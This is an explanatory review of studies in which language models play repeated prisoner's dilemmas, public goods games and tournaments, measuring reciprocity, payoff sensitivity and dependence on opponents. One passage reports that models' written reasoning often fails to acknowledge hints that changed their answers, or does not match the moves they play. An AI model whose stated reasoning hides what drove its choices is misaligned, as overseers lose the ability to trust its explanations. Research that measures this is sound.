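# Language models as strategic agents in repeated games: how they respond to payoffs, to past moves and to their opponents

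## How games measure reciprocity, response to payoffs and dependence on the opponent

In a repeated game, the same players make choices that affect one another, see the result, and choose again. Economists, political scientists and biologists have long used such games to study how cooperation starts and why it breaks down. Since about 2023, researchers have also had language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, play them. People increasingly let these models negotiate and buy on their behalf, sometimes dealing with another model, and a game with known rules is a convenient way to observe how a model behaves toward others.

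Experiments with repeated games can test whether a model reciprocates its opponent's moves, whether it plays differently when the payoffs (what a player gains or loses from each outcome) change, and whether its play depends on whom it faces. An overall cooperation rate is not enough to establish any of these, because a model that cooperates in 70 per cent of rounds may be matching its opponent's moves or ignoring them.

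### The prisoner's dilemma

In the standard game for this purpose, two players simultaneously choose, without talking, to cooperate or defect. In the table, the first number in each cell is the payoff to the player who chooses the row.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes the prisoner's dilemma as the simplest social dilemma, a game in which individual and group interests conflict. A player gets more by defecting than by cooperating, 5 instead of 3 if the other player cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other player defects. But if both defect, each gets 1, whereas each would have gotten 3 if both had cooperated.

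Game theorists label the four payoffs T (the temptation to defect on a cooperator, here 5), R (the reward for joint cooperation, 3), P (the punishment for joint defection, 1) and S (the "sucker's" payoff for cooperating with a defector, 0). Any two-player game of this form with T > R > P > S is a prisoner's dilemma. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016), a survey of experiments with people, points out that experimenters often add the condition 2R > T + S. Under this condition, two players can't do better by taking turns exploiting each other than by cooperating throughout. The payoffs here meet it, since 2R is 6 and T + S is 5.

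### What repetition changes

If the same two players meet again, defecting in one round can lower a player's payoff in later rounds. How much the player can expect to lose depends on the continuation probability, δ, which is the chance that another round follows the current one.

Suppose the other player follows grim trigger, the rule of cooperating until the opponent defects once and defecting ever after. A player who always cooperates with such an opponent earns 3 now, an expected 3δ from the next round, 3δ² from the one after, and so on, which sums to 3/(1 − δ). A player who defects earns 5 once. After that the opponent defects for good, the best reply is to defect as well, and each later round brings 1, so the total is 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation is at least as good when

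3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, or δ ≥ 0.5. The general threshold is (T − R)/(T − P). When δ = 0.5, a game lasts two rounds on average, so with these payoffs players can sustain cooperation even when they expect a fairly short game.

Above the threshold, cooperation can be sustained, but it will not necessarily occur. Two players who always defect are also in equilibrium at every value of δ, because neither gains by switching alone. A player who is unsure of the opponent must also consider S, the payoff for cooperating while the opponent defects, which does not appear in the threshold. If the opponent is equally likely to follow grim trigger or to always defect, grim trigger is the better of those two rules only when δ is at least 0.6. A model that defects at δ = 0.55 has therefore not necessarily made a mistake. In the human experiments that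 Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled, cooperation was more common when it could be sustained in equilibrium, and when grim trigger was the better rule against an opponent equally likely to use either, but it varied a great deal from one experiment to the next.

Tit-for-tat is a milder rule. A player using it cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move, so each defection is punished once and cooperation resumes after the opponent cooperates again. Because the punishment is milder, it deters defection only if future rounds count for more. A player who defects once against tit-for-tat and then returns to cooperation earns 5 and 0 over two rounds instead of 3 and 3. Steady cooperation therefore earns at least as much only if 3 + 3δ ≥ 5, or δ ≥ 2/3.

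Tit-for-tat became famous by winning both of the tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran in the early 1980s, in which computer programs submitted by entrants played the repeated game. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry reports that it came fourteenth out of fifty in a tournament run in nearly the same way about twenty years later. No rule is best against every set of opponents. Tit-for-tat also copes poorly with errors, because when both players use it, one mistaken defection starts a long run of alternating defections.

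All of this assumes that nobody knows which round will be the last. If both players know that the game has ten rounds, they can reason backward from the end. In round ten there are no later rounds to affect, so both defect. Their choices in round nine then cannot affect round ten, so both defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. By this argument, called backward induction, constant defection is the only fully consistent solution of a game with a known length. People do not play that way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they play long games of fixed length much as they play open-ended ones until the last few rounds, which suggests that the argument's assumptions are too strong. It requires each player to be certain that the other is rational, and to stay certain even after seeing moves that a rational player would never have made.

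The argument also depends on the opponent. Against one that always plays tit-for-tat for ten rounds, constant defection earns 14 points (5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine). Cooperating for nine rounds and defecting in the tenth earns 32, the highest possible total. Experimenters who announce the number of rounds are therefore running a different test from those who announce a continuation probability, and a defection in the final round is informative only when the number of rounds is announced.

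### Three things to measure

Reciprocity means cooperating more after the other side cooperated than after it defected. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) measures how often each model cooperates in the round after its opponent cooperated, and how often in the round after its opponent defected. The first rate minus the second is the model's reciprocity, and the second rate alone is its forgiveness. Tit-for-tat has a reciprocity of 100 percentage points, while always cooperating and always defecting both have a reciprocity of zero.

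The measure looks back only one round, so it can miss responses to earlier moves. If a grim-trigger player's opponent defects in round one and cooperates from then on, the player defects in round two, after a defection, and in every later round, after cooperation. Its measured reciprocity is zero, even though it keeps defecting because of the opponent's first move. Dal Bó and Fréchette raise this objection to studying strategies by relating each move only to the previous round. They also object that the opponent's last move may itself have been a response to the player's own earlier one. Studies also define their measures differently. *Nicer Than Humans* (Fontana, Pierri and Aiello, 2024) bases its forgiveness score partly on the times an opponent went back to cooperating and the player kept defecting, so its figures are not directly comparable with Affonso's.

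Payoff sensitivity is a change in play caused by a change in the payoffs or in the odds that determine them. Measuring it takes at least two games that are identical in everything else, including the wording. The choice of which payoffs to change matters because some changes leave the incentives the same. Multiplying every payoff by ten, to 50, 30, 10 and 0, leaves the threshold at (50 − 30)/(50 − 10) = 0.5, so a player that only maximises its expected score should not change its play. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) rescales payoffs in this way to separate the effect of their size from that of the incentives. If a model's play changes, it may be treating large sums more cautiously than small ones, as many people do, or the bigger numbers may prompt different associations from its training text. Dal Bó and Fréchette found no significant effect of rescaling for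 people playing the repeated game.

Raising only R from 3 to 4, by contrast, lowers the threshold to (5 − 4)/(5 − 1) = 0.25. At a continuation probability of 0.4, grim trigger can therefore sustain cooperation in the new game but not in the old one. This gives a score-maximiser a reason to change its play, and theory at least predicts the direction. If a model plays the same way after this change, that suggests the payoffs have little influence on its play, whereas ignoring a change of scale is consistent with good reasoning about payoffs.

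Counterpart dependence is any difference in play or results that comes from who the other players are. It takes three forms, and each needs a different comparison. First, a model may react to the opponent's moves, for instance by cooperating with a cooperator and defecting against a defector. Second, it may react to the opponent's stated identity. Researchers can test this by telling the model that it faces a person, then that it faces a copy of itself, and checking whether its choice changes when the history of moves is the same. Third, results may differ between opponents even when the model's behaviour does not. A model that always cooperates earns 3 a round with another cooperator and nothing with a constant defector, though it plays the same way against both. A ranking of models by score is therefore poor evidence that a model adapts.

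### Self-play, cross-play and scripted opponents

Self-play, in which every player is the same model, is the easiest experiment to run but the least informative about reciprocity. The table shows how often a player using each of four simple rules would cooperate in a ten-round game.

| Rule | In self-play | Against constant defection | Against one defection in round 1, then cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
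| Always cooperate | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Tit-for-tat | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| Grim trigger | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Always defect | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In self-play, the unconditional cooperator, the tit-for-tat player and the grim-trigger player all cooperate for ten rounds and score 30 points each, so their records are identical. Because none of them defects, their rate of cooperation after defection cannot be computed. Playing more rounds or repeating the game would not change this.

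A scripted opponent, which follows a fixed rule written by the experimenter, can provide the missing provocation. An opponent that always defects separates the unconditional cooperator from the two players that retaliate. To tell those two apart, the opponent must defect and then return to cooperating, as it does in the last column. *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) included such an opponent to see whether a model would resume cooperating. Tit-for-tat, the most famous script, works poorly for this purpose because it never defects first, so it cannot distinguish between players that also never defect first.

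Fontana and colleagues used games of 100 rounds against opponents that cooperate at random with a set probability. These opponents produce plenty of both cooperation and defection, and their moves can't be reactions to what the model did earlier. But because the model can't influence them, its best response, the play that earns most, is to defect in every round. A model that faithfully reciprocates therefore loses points.

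Cross-play, a game between different models, is closer to what happens when agents from several companies meet, but it gives the experimenter less control. If two models cooperate in nine rounds out of ten, either could be responsible. *Interactive Benchmarks* (Yue, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) pairs every model with every other one and scores each by its average payoff per round. The resulting ranking depends on which models are in the group. Adding one habitual defector lowers the scores of unconditional cooperators, but lowers a grim-trigger player's score only slightly.

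### More than two players

Reciprocity is harder to practise and to measure with more than two players, as the public goods game shows. Five players each hold 10 points and decide whether to contribute them to a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by 2.5 and divides it equally among all five, including any who didn't contribute. Each contribution of 10 therefore becomes 25 and returns 5 to every player. Everyone ends with 25 points if all contribute and with 10 if nobody does. If only one player holds back, that player keeps 10, gets 20 from the pot and ends with 30, while the contributors end with 20 each. Contributing always leaves the contributor 5 points worse off but increases the group's total, so this is a social dilemma with the same logic as the two-player game.

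A contributor who wants to punish the player who held back can only do so by ceasing to contribute. That takes 5 points each from the offender and the three players who did nothing wrong, and leaves the punisher 5 points better off in that round. An observer therefore can't distinguish retaliation from free-riding. If the players see only the size of the pot, they can tell from a total of 40 points instead of 50 that someone kept their money, but not who. "After the other side cooperated" also no longer has a single meaning, so the experimenter has to report a separate conditional rate for each number of other players who contributed.

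The threshold formula doesn't account for these difficulties. If all five players follow grim trigger and stop contributing after any defection, the formula gives (30 − 25)/(30 − 10) = 0.25, half the value in the two-player game above. Cooperation should therefore be easier in theory, but it now depends on four other people, and a single doubtful one is enough to end it. In *Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas*, Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2025) tested the effect of group size directly with human players and found that cooperation fell as the group grew, even though they had chosen payoffs that kept the threshold the same.

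Larger groups also allow coalitions. Suppose three players divide 90 points by majority vote. Two of them can take 45 each and leave the third with nothing, but the third can then offer one of them 50 and keep 40. Some majority can overturn any division. A two-player game has no counterpart to this problem. Requiring unanimity prevents a majority from shutting anyone out, but it gives each player a veto, which they can use to hold up the other two. Wolitzky (2022), in *Cooperation in Large Societies*, a survey of the theory, stresses that the scope for cooperation in large populations depends on how people interact, what they know and which rewards and punishments are feasible. The rules of a multi-player experiment fix all of these, so its results depend on those rules as much as on the models.

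### How a language model takes part

A language model receives text and produces text, and by itself it carries nothing over from one request to the next, so the experimenter has to put the game into writing. Most studies use some version of the procedure in Akata and colleagues. The prompt, the text sent to the model, states the rules and payoffs in ordinary sentences, lists both players' moves and earnings in every earlier round, and asks for the next move. A program reads the answer, adds both players' moves to the history and sends the longer prompt for the following round. During the game, the model can learn about its opponent only by rereading this list.

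Small choices in the prompt can affect the result. Some prompts tell the model to collect as many points as possible and others leave the aim open, which matters if the purpose is to find out what the model would do unasked. Many experimenters use bare letters because the words "cooperate" and "defect" have moral connotations, but *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) finds that models favour particular action letters. Affonso guards against this by drawing the labels at random from six pairs of letters and shuffling the order of the options. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) keeps the labels A and B in the same order throughout its main experiment, and describes this as an unresolved question about its robustness.

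Fontana and colleagues checked whether the model understood the game by asking it questions with known answers, such as the lowest payoff available in a round or the move a player made in round five. They also varied how many past rounds the prompt included. A model that sees only the last ten rounds cannot retaliate for anything that happened earlier, even if it would otherwise do so. Since models answer partly at random under usual settings, the same game has to be run many times, and ten rounds of one game provide much less evidence than ten separate games.

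The program must also extract a legal move from the reply. Yue and colleagues, in a poker test, allow one retry after an invalid answer and then make the player fold, so a formatting failure appears in the data as a strategic choice. Extracting a move from free text is riskier. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, compared what models concluded in writing with what they then played at poker. When a program searched the reasoning of Claude Haiku 4.5 for phrases such as "should raise", its conclusions and moves seemed to disagree in 26.4 per cent of cases. When the model had to mark its decision with a tag, the figure was 0.7 per cent, so nearly all of the apparent inconsistency came from the search method.

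Many experiments also collect the reasoning that a model writes before it moves, but this reasoning may not reliably show the model's motives. Wang's models played the move they announced, but that move often did not follow from their reasoning. In one hand, Claude Haiku 4.5 estimated its chance of winning at 42 per cent, when 16.7 per cent would have justified staying in. It restated a rule that required a raise, then only matched the bet. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) added hints to multiple-choice questions given to 12 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. When a hint changed a model's answer, the rate at which the model acknowledged the hint's influence in its written reasoning ranged from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

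These were not repeated games, and the evidence is mixed. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), reviewing earlier work, notes that written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to reach the answer. A model may not need written reasoning to choose between two letters after a few rounds of play. The reasoning is most useful as a source of guesses to test in further experiments. If a model writes that it is defecting because the game is about to end, the experimenter can remove the announcement of the last round from the prompt and see whether the model still defects.

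## Tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma

Axelrod's tournaments pitted fixed programs against one another. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, added language models and let the successful players multiply. Their seven tournaments used the payoffs in the table above (5, 3, 1 and 0) and produced 31,949 decisions, each with a short written reason. The models were OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash and, in one tournament only, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku.

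Six of the tournaments began with 24 players: two copies each of an OpenAI model, a Gemini model and ten classic strategies. The classic strategies included tit-for-tat, grim trigger and win-stay lose-shift, which repeats its move after earning 3 or 5 points and switches after earning 1 or 0. Suspicious tit-for-tat opens with defection and then copies its opponent. A "Bayesian" program estimates which of four simple rules the opponent is following and plays the best response to it. Every player met every other player once in each of five phases, making 276 matches per phase. The models' prompt contained an instruction to maximise their total score, along with the payoffs, the moves so far and the chance that the match would end after each round.

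### How the populations change

After each phase, a program works out how many copies of each strategy enter the next one:

new number = old number × (strategy's points per move ÷ average points per move)²

The average counts each surviving strategy once, however many copies it has. The program rounds the results to whole numbers, then adds copies of the best scorer or removes copies of the worst until there are 24 players again.

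With so few players, rounding makes it harder for a strategy with few copies to gain another. A strategy with two copies that scores 10 per cent above average gets 2 × 1.1² = 2.42, which rounds back to two. It must score about 12 per cent above average to gain a third copy, whereas a strategy with eight copies needs to score only about 3 per cent above average to gain a ninth. The table gives the numbers at the start of the fifth phase.

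| Models | Chance of ending after each round | OpenAI | Gemini | Most numerous classic strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gemini 1.5 Flash | 10% | 2 | 2 | Win-stay lose-shift 6, grim trigger 5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gemini 1.5 Flash | 25% | 2 | 2 | Tit-for-tat 3 |
| GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10% | 3 | 2 | Bayesian 7 |
| GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25% | 2 | 2 | No change from the start |
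| GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75% | 0 | 16 | Suspicious tit-for-tat 8 |
| GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, with a random player put back each phase | 10% | 2 | 3 | Bayesian 4, generous tit-for-tat 4 |

The seventh tournament, also with a 10 per cent chance of ending, started with four copies each of GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 3 Haiku, the Bayesian program and a random player. Gemini and the Bayesian program finished with six copies each, Claude with five, GPT-4o mini with three and the random player with none.

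Payne and Alloui-Cros call the models highly competitive. The models survived in nearly every tournament, but in the first six they ranked between fourth and ninth of twelve by points per move. Each tournament ran only once, so GPT-4o mini's one extra copy in the third row is weak evidence of anything. The population in the fourth row stayed the same because no strategy got far enough from the average to overcome the rounding, though their scores may have differed.

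### Three expected lengths

If a match has a 10, 25 or 75 per cent chance of ending after each round, the continuation probability is 0.9, 0.75 or 0.25, and the average match lasts 10, 4 or 1.33 rounds. A cap of 30 rounds shortens the longest matches slightly. With these payoffs, grim trigger can sustain cooperation when the continuation probability is at least 0.5, and tit-for-tat when it is at least about 0.67, so cooperation is sustainable in the first two conditions but not in the third. Against grim trigger, a player who always cooperates can expect 30 points at a continuation probability of 0.9, and one who always defects can expect 14. The totals are 12 and 8 at 0.75, and 4 and 5.33 at 0.25, where defection scores more.

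Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated in 85.2 per cent of its moves in the longest games, which had a 10 per cent chance of ending after each round. Its rate fell to 76.8 per cent when that chance was 25 per cent, and to 2.2 per cent when it was 75 per cent. GPT-4o mini's rates were 87.6, 87.1 and 95.7 per cent. Payne and Alloui-Cros read the whole pattern as evidence that Gemini adapts and OpenAI's model doesn't. The shortest games support this, but the step from 10 to 25 per cent doesn't. Cooperating with a reciprocator still scores far higher than defecting at 25 per cent, so a player has no need to cooperate less, and Gemini's drop of eight points is harder to justify than GPT-4o mini's steady rate. The experiment also tested nothing between 25 and 75 per cent, so it can't show whether Gemini switches near the threshold where defection becomes the better choice or simply reacts to a high chance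 of ending.

### What the models did after each outcome

Payne and Alloui-Cros recorded the percentage of moves on which the model cooperated after each outcome of the previous round.

| Model and tournament | After both cooperated | After being exploited | After exploiting the opponent | After both defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, 10% | 99.2 | 15.5 | 33.3 | 8.9 |
| GPT-4o mini, 25% | 99.5 | 18.5 | 55.9 | 16.0 |
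| GPT-4o mini, 75% | 100 | 16.7 | never arose | never arose |
| GPT-4o mini, 10% with random player put back | 99.3 | 23.4 | 45.1 | 11.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, 10% | 99.2 | 3.4 | 20.2 | 8.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, 25% | 98.1 | 1.7 | 12.8 | 12.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, 75% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, 10% with random player put back | 99.1 | 11.0 | 18.8 | 6.5 |
| GPT-4o mini, seventh tournament | 99.6 | 47.3 | 32.3 | 16.3 |
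| Gemini 2.5 Flash, seventh tournament | 99.2 | 9.1 | 15.9 | 15.1 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, seventh tournament | 98.7 | 62.6 | 64.7 | 39.7 |

Outside the shortest games, all three models reciprocated. They almost never broke off mutual cooperation, and even GPT-4o mini, supposedly the trusting model, usually defected after being exploited. They differed in how readily they returned to cooperation. Claude 3 Haiku cooperated in most rounds after its opponent had exploited it, while Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly ever did.

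GPT-4o mini's rate after being exploited rose from 15.5 to 47.3 per cent between two tournaments that had the same payoffs and the same chance of ending, and differed only in the opponents. The model saw the earlier moves of the match, and a defection by a usually cooperative partner may warrant a different response from one by a habitual defector. These rates therefore describe how a model plays against particular opponents.

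### Why cooperation failed in the shortest games

When three in four matches end after a single round, a player that opens with cooperation and punishes defection usually has no chance to retaliate, so in most matches it plays exactly like one that always cooperates. GPT-4o mini retaliated in five of the roughly six cases in which an opponent exploited it and the match continued, but this could not make up for the zeros it had already scored.

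Tit-for-tat and GPT-4o mini had both disappeared by the third phase, and grim trigger by the fourth. The only survivors were Gemini 2.5 Flash and suspicious tit-for-tat, the one classic rule that opens with defection. GPT-4o mini, like the classic reciprocators, failed because it opened with cooperation. Its prompt stated the 75 per cent chance that the game would end after each round, so unlike tit-for-tat, it had the information it needed to play differently.

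Gemini averaged 2.207 points per move in the tournament and GPT-4o mini averaged 2.171, but these scores are not directly comparable because they cover different phases. GPT-4o mini's average covers only the first two phases, when many cooperators remained, while Gemini's also includes the later phases, when defectors mostly played one another.

### What the written reasons add

Two language models labelled a random tenth of the written reasons by whether each mentioned the likely length of the match and whether it discussed the opponent. In the shortest games, 146 of Gemini's 148 sampled reasons mentioned length, compared with 3 of GPT-4o mini's 10. In one reason, an OpenAI model mentions the 75 per cent chance of the match ending but cooperates anyway to build trust for later rounds.

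In just one case in its sample, Gemini mentioned the length of the match and still cooperated. The match had a 75 per cent chance of ending after each round, but Gemini calculated that it would last four rounds on average, which is three times too long and would be correct for a 25 per cent chance. Payne and Alloui-Cros take this as a sign that the reasoning produces the move, since the mistaken calculation came with a mistaken move. They also note that OpenAI's models retaliated after a defection 76.2 per cent of the time when they discussed the opponent in their reasons, and never when they did not. That correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model already inclined to retaliate would naturally mention the opponent's defection when asked to explain itself.

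A better test is to change what a model attends to and see whether its play changes. *SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) did something close to this with small open-weight models. Qwen3-8B often assumed in its reasoning that the opponent would cooperate with some fixed probability p. Cooperating would then earn 3p and defecting 5p + (1 − p) = 4p + 1, which is always more. This is correct for a single round, but in a repeated game p may depend on the player's own last move.

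The experimenters then reminded the models that the best move for one round may not give the highest total over the whole game. In games with an announced length of 30 rounds, they measured how much more often a model cooperated with two generous scripted opponents than with two extortionate ones. The generous scripts always cooperated after the model cooperated and sometimes cooperated after it defected. The extortionate scripts never cooperated after a defection and only sometimes did after cooperation. With the reminder, Qwen3-8B's difference rose from 53 to 80 percentage points, mainly because it kept cooperating with the generous opponents. Llama-3.1-8B, which has no separate reasoning stage, did not improve. It cooperated slightly more with the extortionate opponents than with the generous ones, both before the reminder (by 12 points) and after it (by 10 points).

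Qwen3-8B was the only reasoning model to get the reminder. Jung and colleagues show a larger jump for reasoning models as a group, from 29 to 80 points, but the first figure is an average of three models and the second is Qwen3-8B alone. A bigger difference between opponents also doesn't necessarily mean a better score. Under the script's probabilities, always cooperating with the stronger extortioner earns about 1.9 points a round and always defecting earns 1, so a player who reciprocates by retaliating scores lower.

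### Newer models and the length of play

Akata and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT-4 played much like grim trigger, unless the prompt warned that the opponent could make mistakes. GPT-4 also defected in every round when the prompt mentioned any chance of the game ending. Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, did not find this second effect in GPT-4o or four other models.

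Instead of running matches and waiting for defections to occur, they described a previous round to the model and asked for its next move. They did so 50 times for the opening and 50 times for each of the four possible outcomes. This gets around the problem that two cooperators never provoke each other. The prompt named the moves L and R, did not mention the prisoner's dilemma and asked for a single letter without explanation. The percentages of cooperation were:

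| Model | First round | After both cooperated | After being exploited | After exploiting the opponent | After both defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82 | 100 | 0 | 2 | 42 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 54 | 100 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100 | 100 | 26 | 98 | 56 |

GPT-4o's answers match grim trigger. Claude Sonnet 4's match a rule called Forgiver, which defects after being exploited and otherwise cooperates. Against Forgiver, a constant defector alternates between earning 5 and 1, starting with 5. This averages 3 a round, the same as steady cooperation. If the game may end at any time, the defector comes out ahead because the 5 comes first, so Forgiver is an equilibrium only in an endless game. Even so, Claude Sonnet 4's strategy won 12 of the 15 tournaments that Pal and colleagues computed from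 the five models' answers.

To test the effect of game length, the researchers added a sentence to the prompt giving the chance that the game would end after each round, set at 1, 10, 20 or 50 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4 used the Forgiver strategy in all four conditions. GPT-5 almost always cooperated in the first round, but it returned to cooperation less often when games were likely to be shorter. Between the 1 and 50 per cent conditions, its cooperation rate fell from 86 to 18 per cent after rounds in which it alone had defected, and from 100 to 64 per cent after mutual defection. Gemini 2.5 Pro cooperated in the first round 98 per cent of the time in the 1 per cent condition and less than half the time in the 50 per cent condition, where two tables in the supplement give different figures (20 and 46 per cent).

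Llama 3.3 responded to the sentence saying that the game might end, but the probability stated in it made little difference. With a 1 per cent chance of ending, the model stopped cooperating after any defection, and it played almost the same way at 50 per cent.

Even in the 50 per cent condition, grim trigger can just sustain cooperation, so a model that keeps cooperating there is not clearly making a mistake. A separate single-round game falls below that threshold. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and GPT-5 never cooperated in it, Gemini 2.5 Pro cooperated in 16 per cent of trials, and Llama 3.3 always cooperated. Most of these models can therefore distinguish a game with future rounds from one without. It is unknown where between these two conditions Claude and GPT-4o would change their play. GPT-4o mini failed within this range in the earlier tournaments.

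Pal and colleagues also had the five models play ten-round games against one another and against copies of themselves. When the prompt said that the game would last at least ten rounds, every model cooperated throughout. When it said exactly ten, GPT-5 in every game cooperated for nine rounds and defected in the last, while the other four models still never defected. Backward induction prescribes defecting in every round, which none of the models did. GPT-5's play is the most profitable against an opponent like tit-for-tat.

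Varying the payoffs produced a similar split. Each player received 10 for joint cooperation, 0 for being exploited, 10 + x for exploiting and x for joint defection, so grim trigger can sustain cooperation only if the discount factor is at least x/10. As x rose from 1 to 9, Gemini 2.5 Pro's cooperation in the first round fell from 92 to 10 per cent, and GPT-5's cooperation after mutual defection fell from 98 to 48 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4 gave the same answers at all nine values of x.

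A player's response to the last round may change when it also sees earlier rounds. When Claude Sonnet 4 was shown two rounds, it always defected if the opponent had exploited it in the first and both players had cooperated in the second, whereas Forgiver would have cooperated.

*Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) reports another tournament against classic strategies, where the models' wins and their lead in points grew with the number of rounds. A lead in total points would grow in longer games even if the advantage per round stayed the same, so this is little evidence of whether the models changed their play.

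### Strategies written in advance

Models can also write a complete strategy before play begins. *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to describe aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies in plain English, then turn them into code. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) repeated the procedure with four newer models: GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

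Each model wrote 25 strategies per attitude under each of three prompts. One prompt described the game directly, one disguised it as a real-world situation such as a trade negotiation, and one had the model criticise and revise its first answer. The strategies played matches of 1,000 rounds. A simulation then followed twelve agents, each with one of the three attitudes. Agents were replaced by copies of others, with higher earners more likely to be copied, until all twelve had the same attitude.

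When runs started with four agents of each kind, aggressive agents took over in 2 to 27 per cent of them, below the 33 per cent expected by chance. Zúñiga Bolívar calls this a cooperative bias, but part of it comes from how badly the models wrote aggressive strategies. The more successful aggressive strategies were those that cooperated more. With the direct prompt, GPT-5.4 Mini's cooperated less than 3 per cent of the time and earned about 1.1 points a round, because their opponents retaliated. Gemini 3.1 Pro's cooperated in 41 to 63 per cent of rounds and earned 2.0 to 2.4 points a round.

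Aggressive takeovers became more common for every model and prompt when each move had a 10 per cent chance of being reversed by error. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the direct prompt, they rose from 2 to 24 per cent of runs.

### Do models have strategic fingerprints?

Payne and Alloui-Cros concluded that each company's models have a distinctive and persistent style, or "strategic fingerprint". They found Gemini ruthless, OpenAI's models overly cooperative and Claude forgiving. Zúñiga Bolívar regards this as independent support for his own finding, and says that the company that made a model is the strongest correlate of the outcome. His figures are weaker evidence for company styles than that suggests. The table shows how often aggression took over in runs that started with eight aggressive agents out of twelve. By chance, it would take over in 67 per cent of these runs. The last two rows come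 from the original study by Willis and colleagues.

| Model | Direct prompt | Disguised game | Revised answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12 | 32 | 59 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24 | 65 | 56 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36 | 60 | 62 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 22 | 46 | 28 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36 | 41 | 50 |
| GPT-4o | 66 | 35 | 49 |

Changing the prompt shifts Claude Sonnet 4.6's figure by 47 points, while the four newer models differ by only 24 points under the direct prompt. Which of the two Gemini models has the higher figure also depends on the prompt. GPT-4o has the highest figure in the first column, although OpenAI is supposedly the cooperative company. Gemini 2.5 Flash was in both studies, so any agreement between them about this one model can't establish a style common to Google's models.

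Pal and colleagues' results are further evidence that models from the same company do not share one strategy. Claude 3 Haiku cooperated 62.6 per cent of the time after being exploited. Claude Sonnet 4 never did, although it was the most likely of the five models to resume cooperation after other kinds of breakdown. OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5 gave opposite answers after mutual defection. Adding one sentence that told the models to maximise their own points made Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o defect in every opening round, while GPT-5 still always cooperated. Some of the contrast with the earlier tournaments may come from the procedure, since the tournaments observed full matches and Pal and colleagues asked about isolated rounds.

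The strongest evidence for a lasting trait is that both Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro respond to the chance that the game will end. GPT-5 also became less forgiving as games got shorter, so this response is not unique to Google's models.

Gemini's success also did not carry over to the trust game that Yue and colleagues ran. The game is a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 0 and −1, in which grim trigger can sustain cooperation at any continuation probability above one third. Of the models tested, including Gemini 3 Flash, only Qwen3-Max (1.867 points a round) and GPT-5 mini (1.836) beat both grim trigger (1.811) and tit-for-tat (1.782). The ranking by cooperation also changes with the game. Zúñiga Bolívar notes that in an earlier experiment by Vallinder and Hughes, in which players decided whether to give to others based on their reputations, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked ahead of Gemini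 1.5 Flash, and GPT-4o came last.

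## Twenty-five models against scripted opponents and one another

Most of the experiments so far compared only a few models. Affonso's study, published in April 2026, had 25 models from seven companies play 38 games. He classes ten as cooperation games: four versions of the prisoner's dilemma, three public goods games and three other group dilemmas. The rest include auctions, bargaining games and coordination games, in which players do best by matching their choices. Most games last ten rounds, and the prompt states the number of rounds and lists every earlier move.

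### Two groups with different opponents

Sixteen of the models, most of them small and cheap to run, played one another, copies of themselves and scripted opponents, with five trials of each pairing in each game. The other nine were larger frontier models: Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, GPT-4.1, GPT-5.3, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They cost 10 to 30 times as much per trial, so they played only the scripted opponents, with one trial per script in each game. The prisoner's dilemma had 13 scripts, including tit-for-tat, grim trigger, constant defection and an "anti-mirror" that plays the opposite of the model's last move.

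Affonso's stated trial counts do not add up. He gives 54,560 trials for the sixteen models and about 3,300 for the nine, but a total of only 51,906. His counts for the individual models do sum to 51,906, with 47,969 for the sixteen and 3,937 for the nine, so 54,560 and 3,300 may be the numbers of trials he planned to run.

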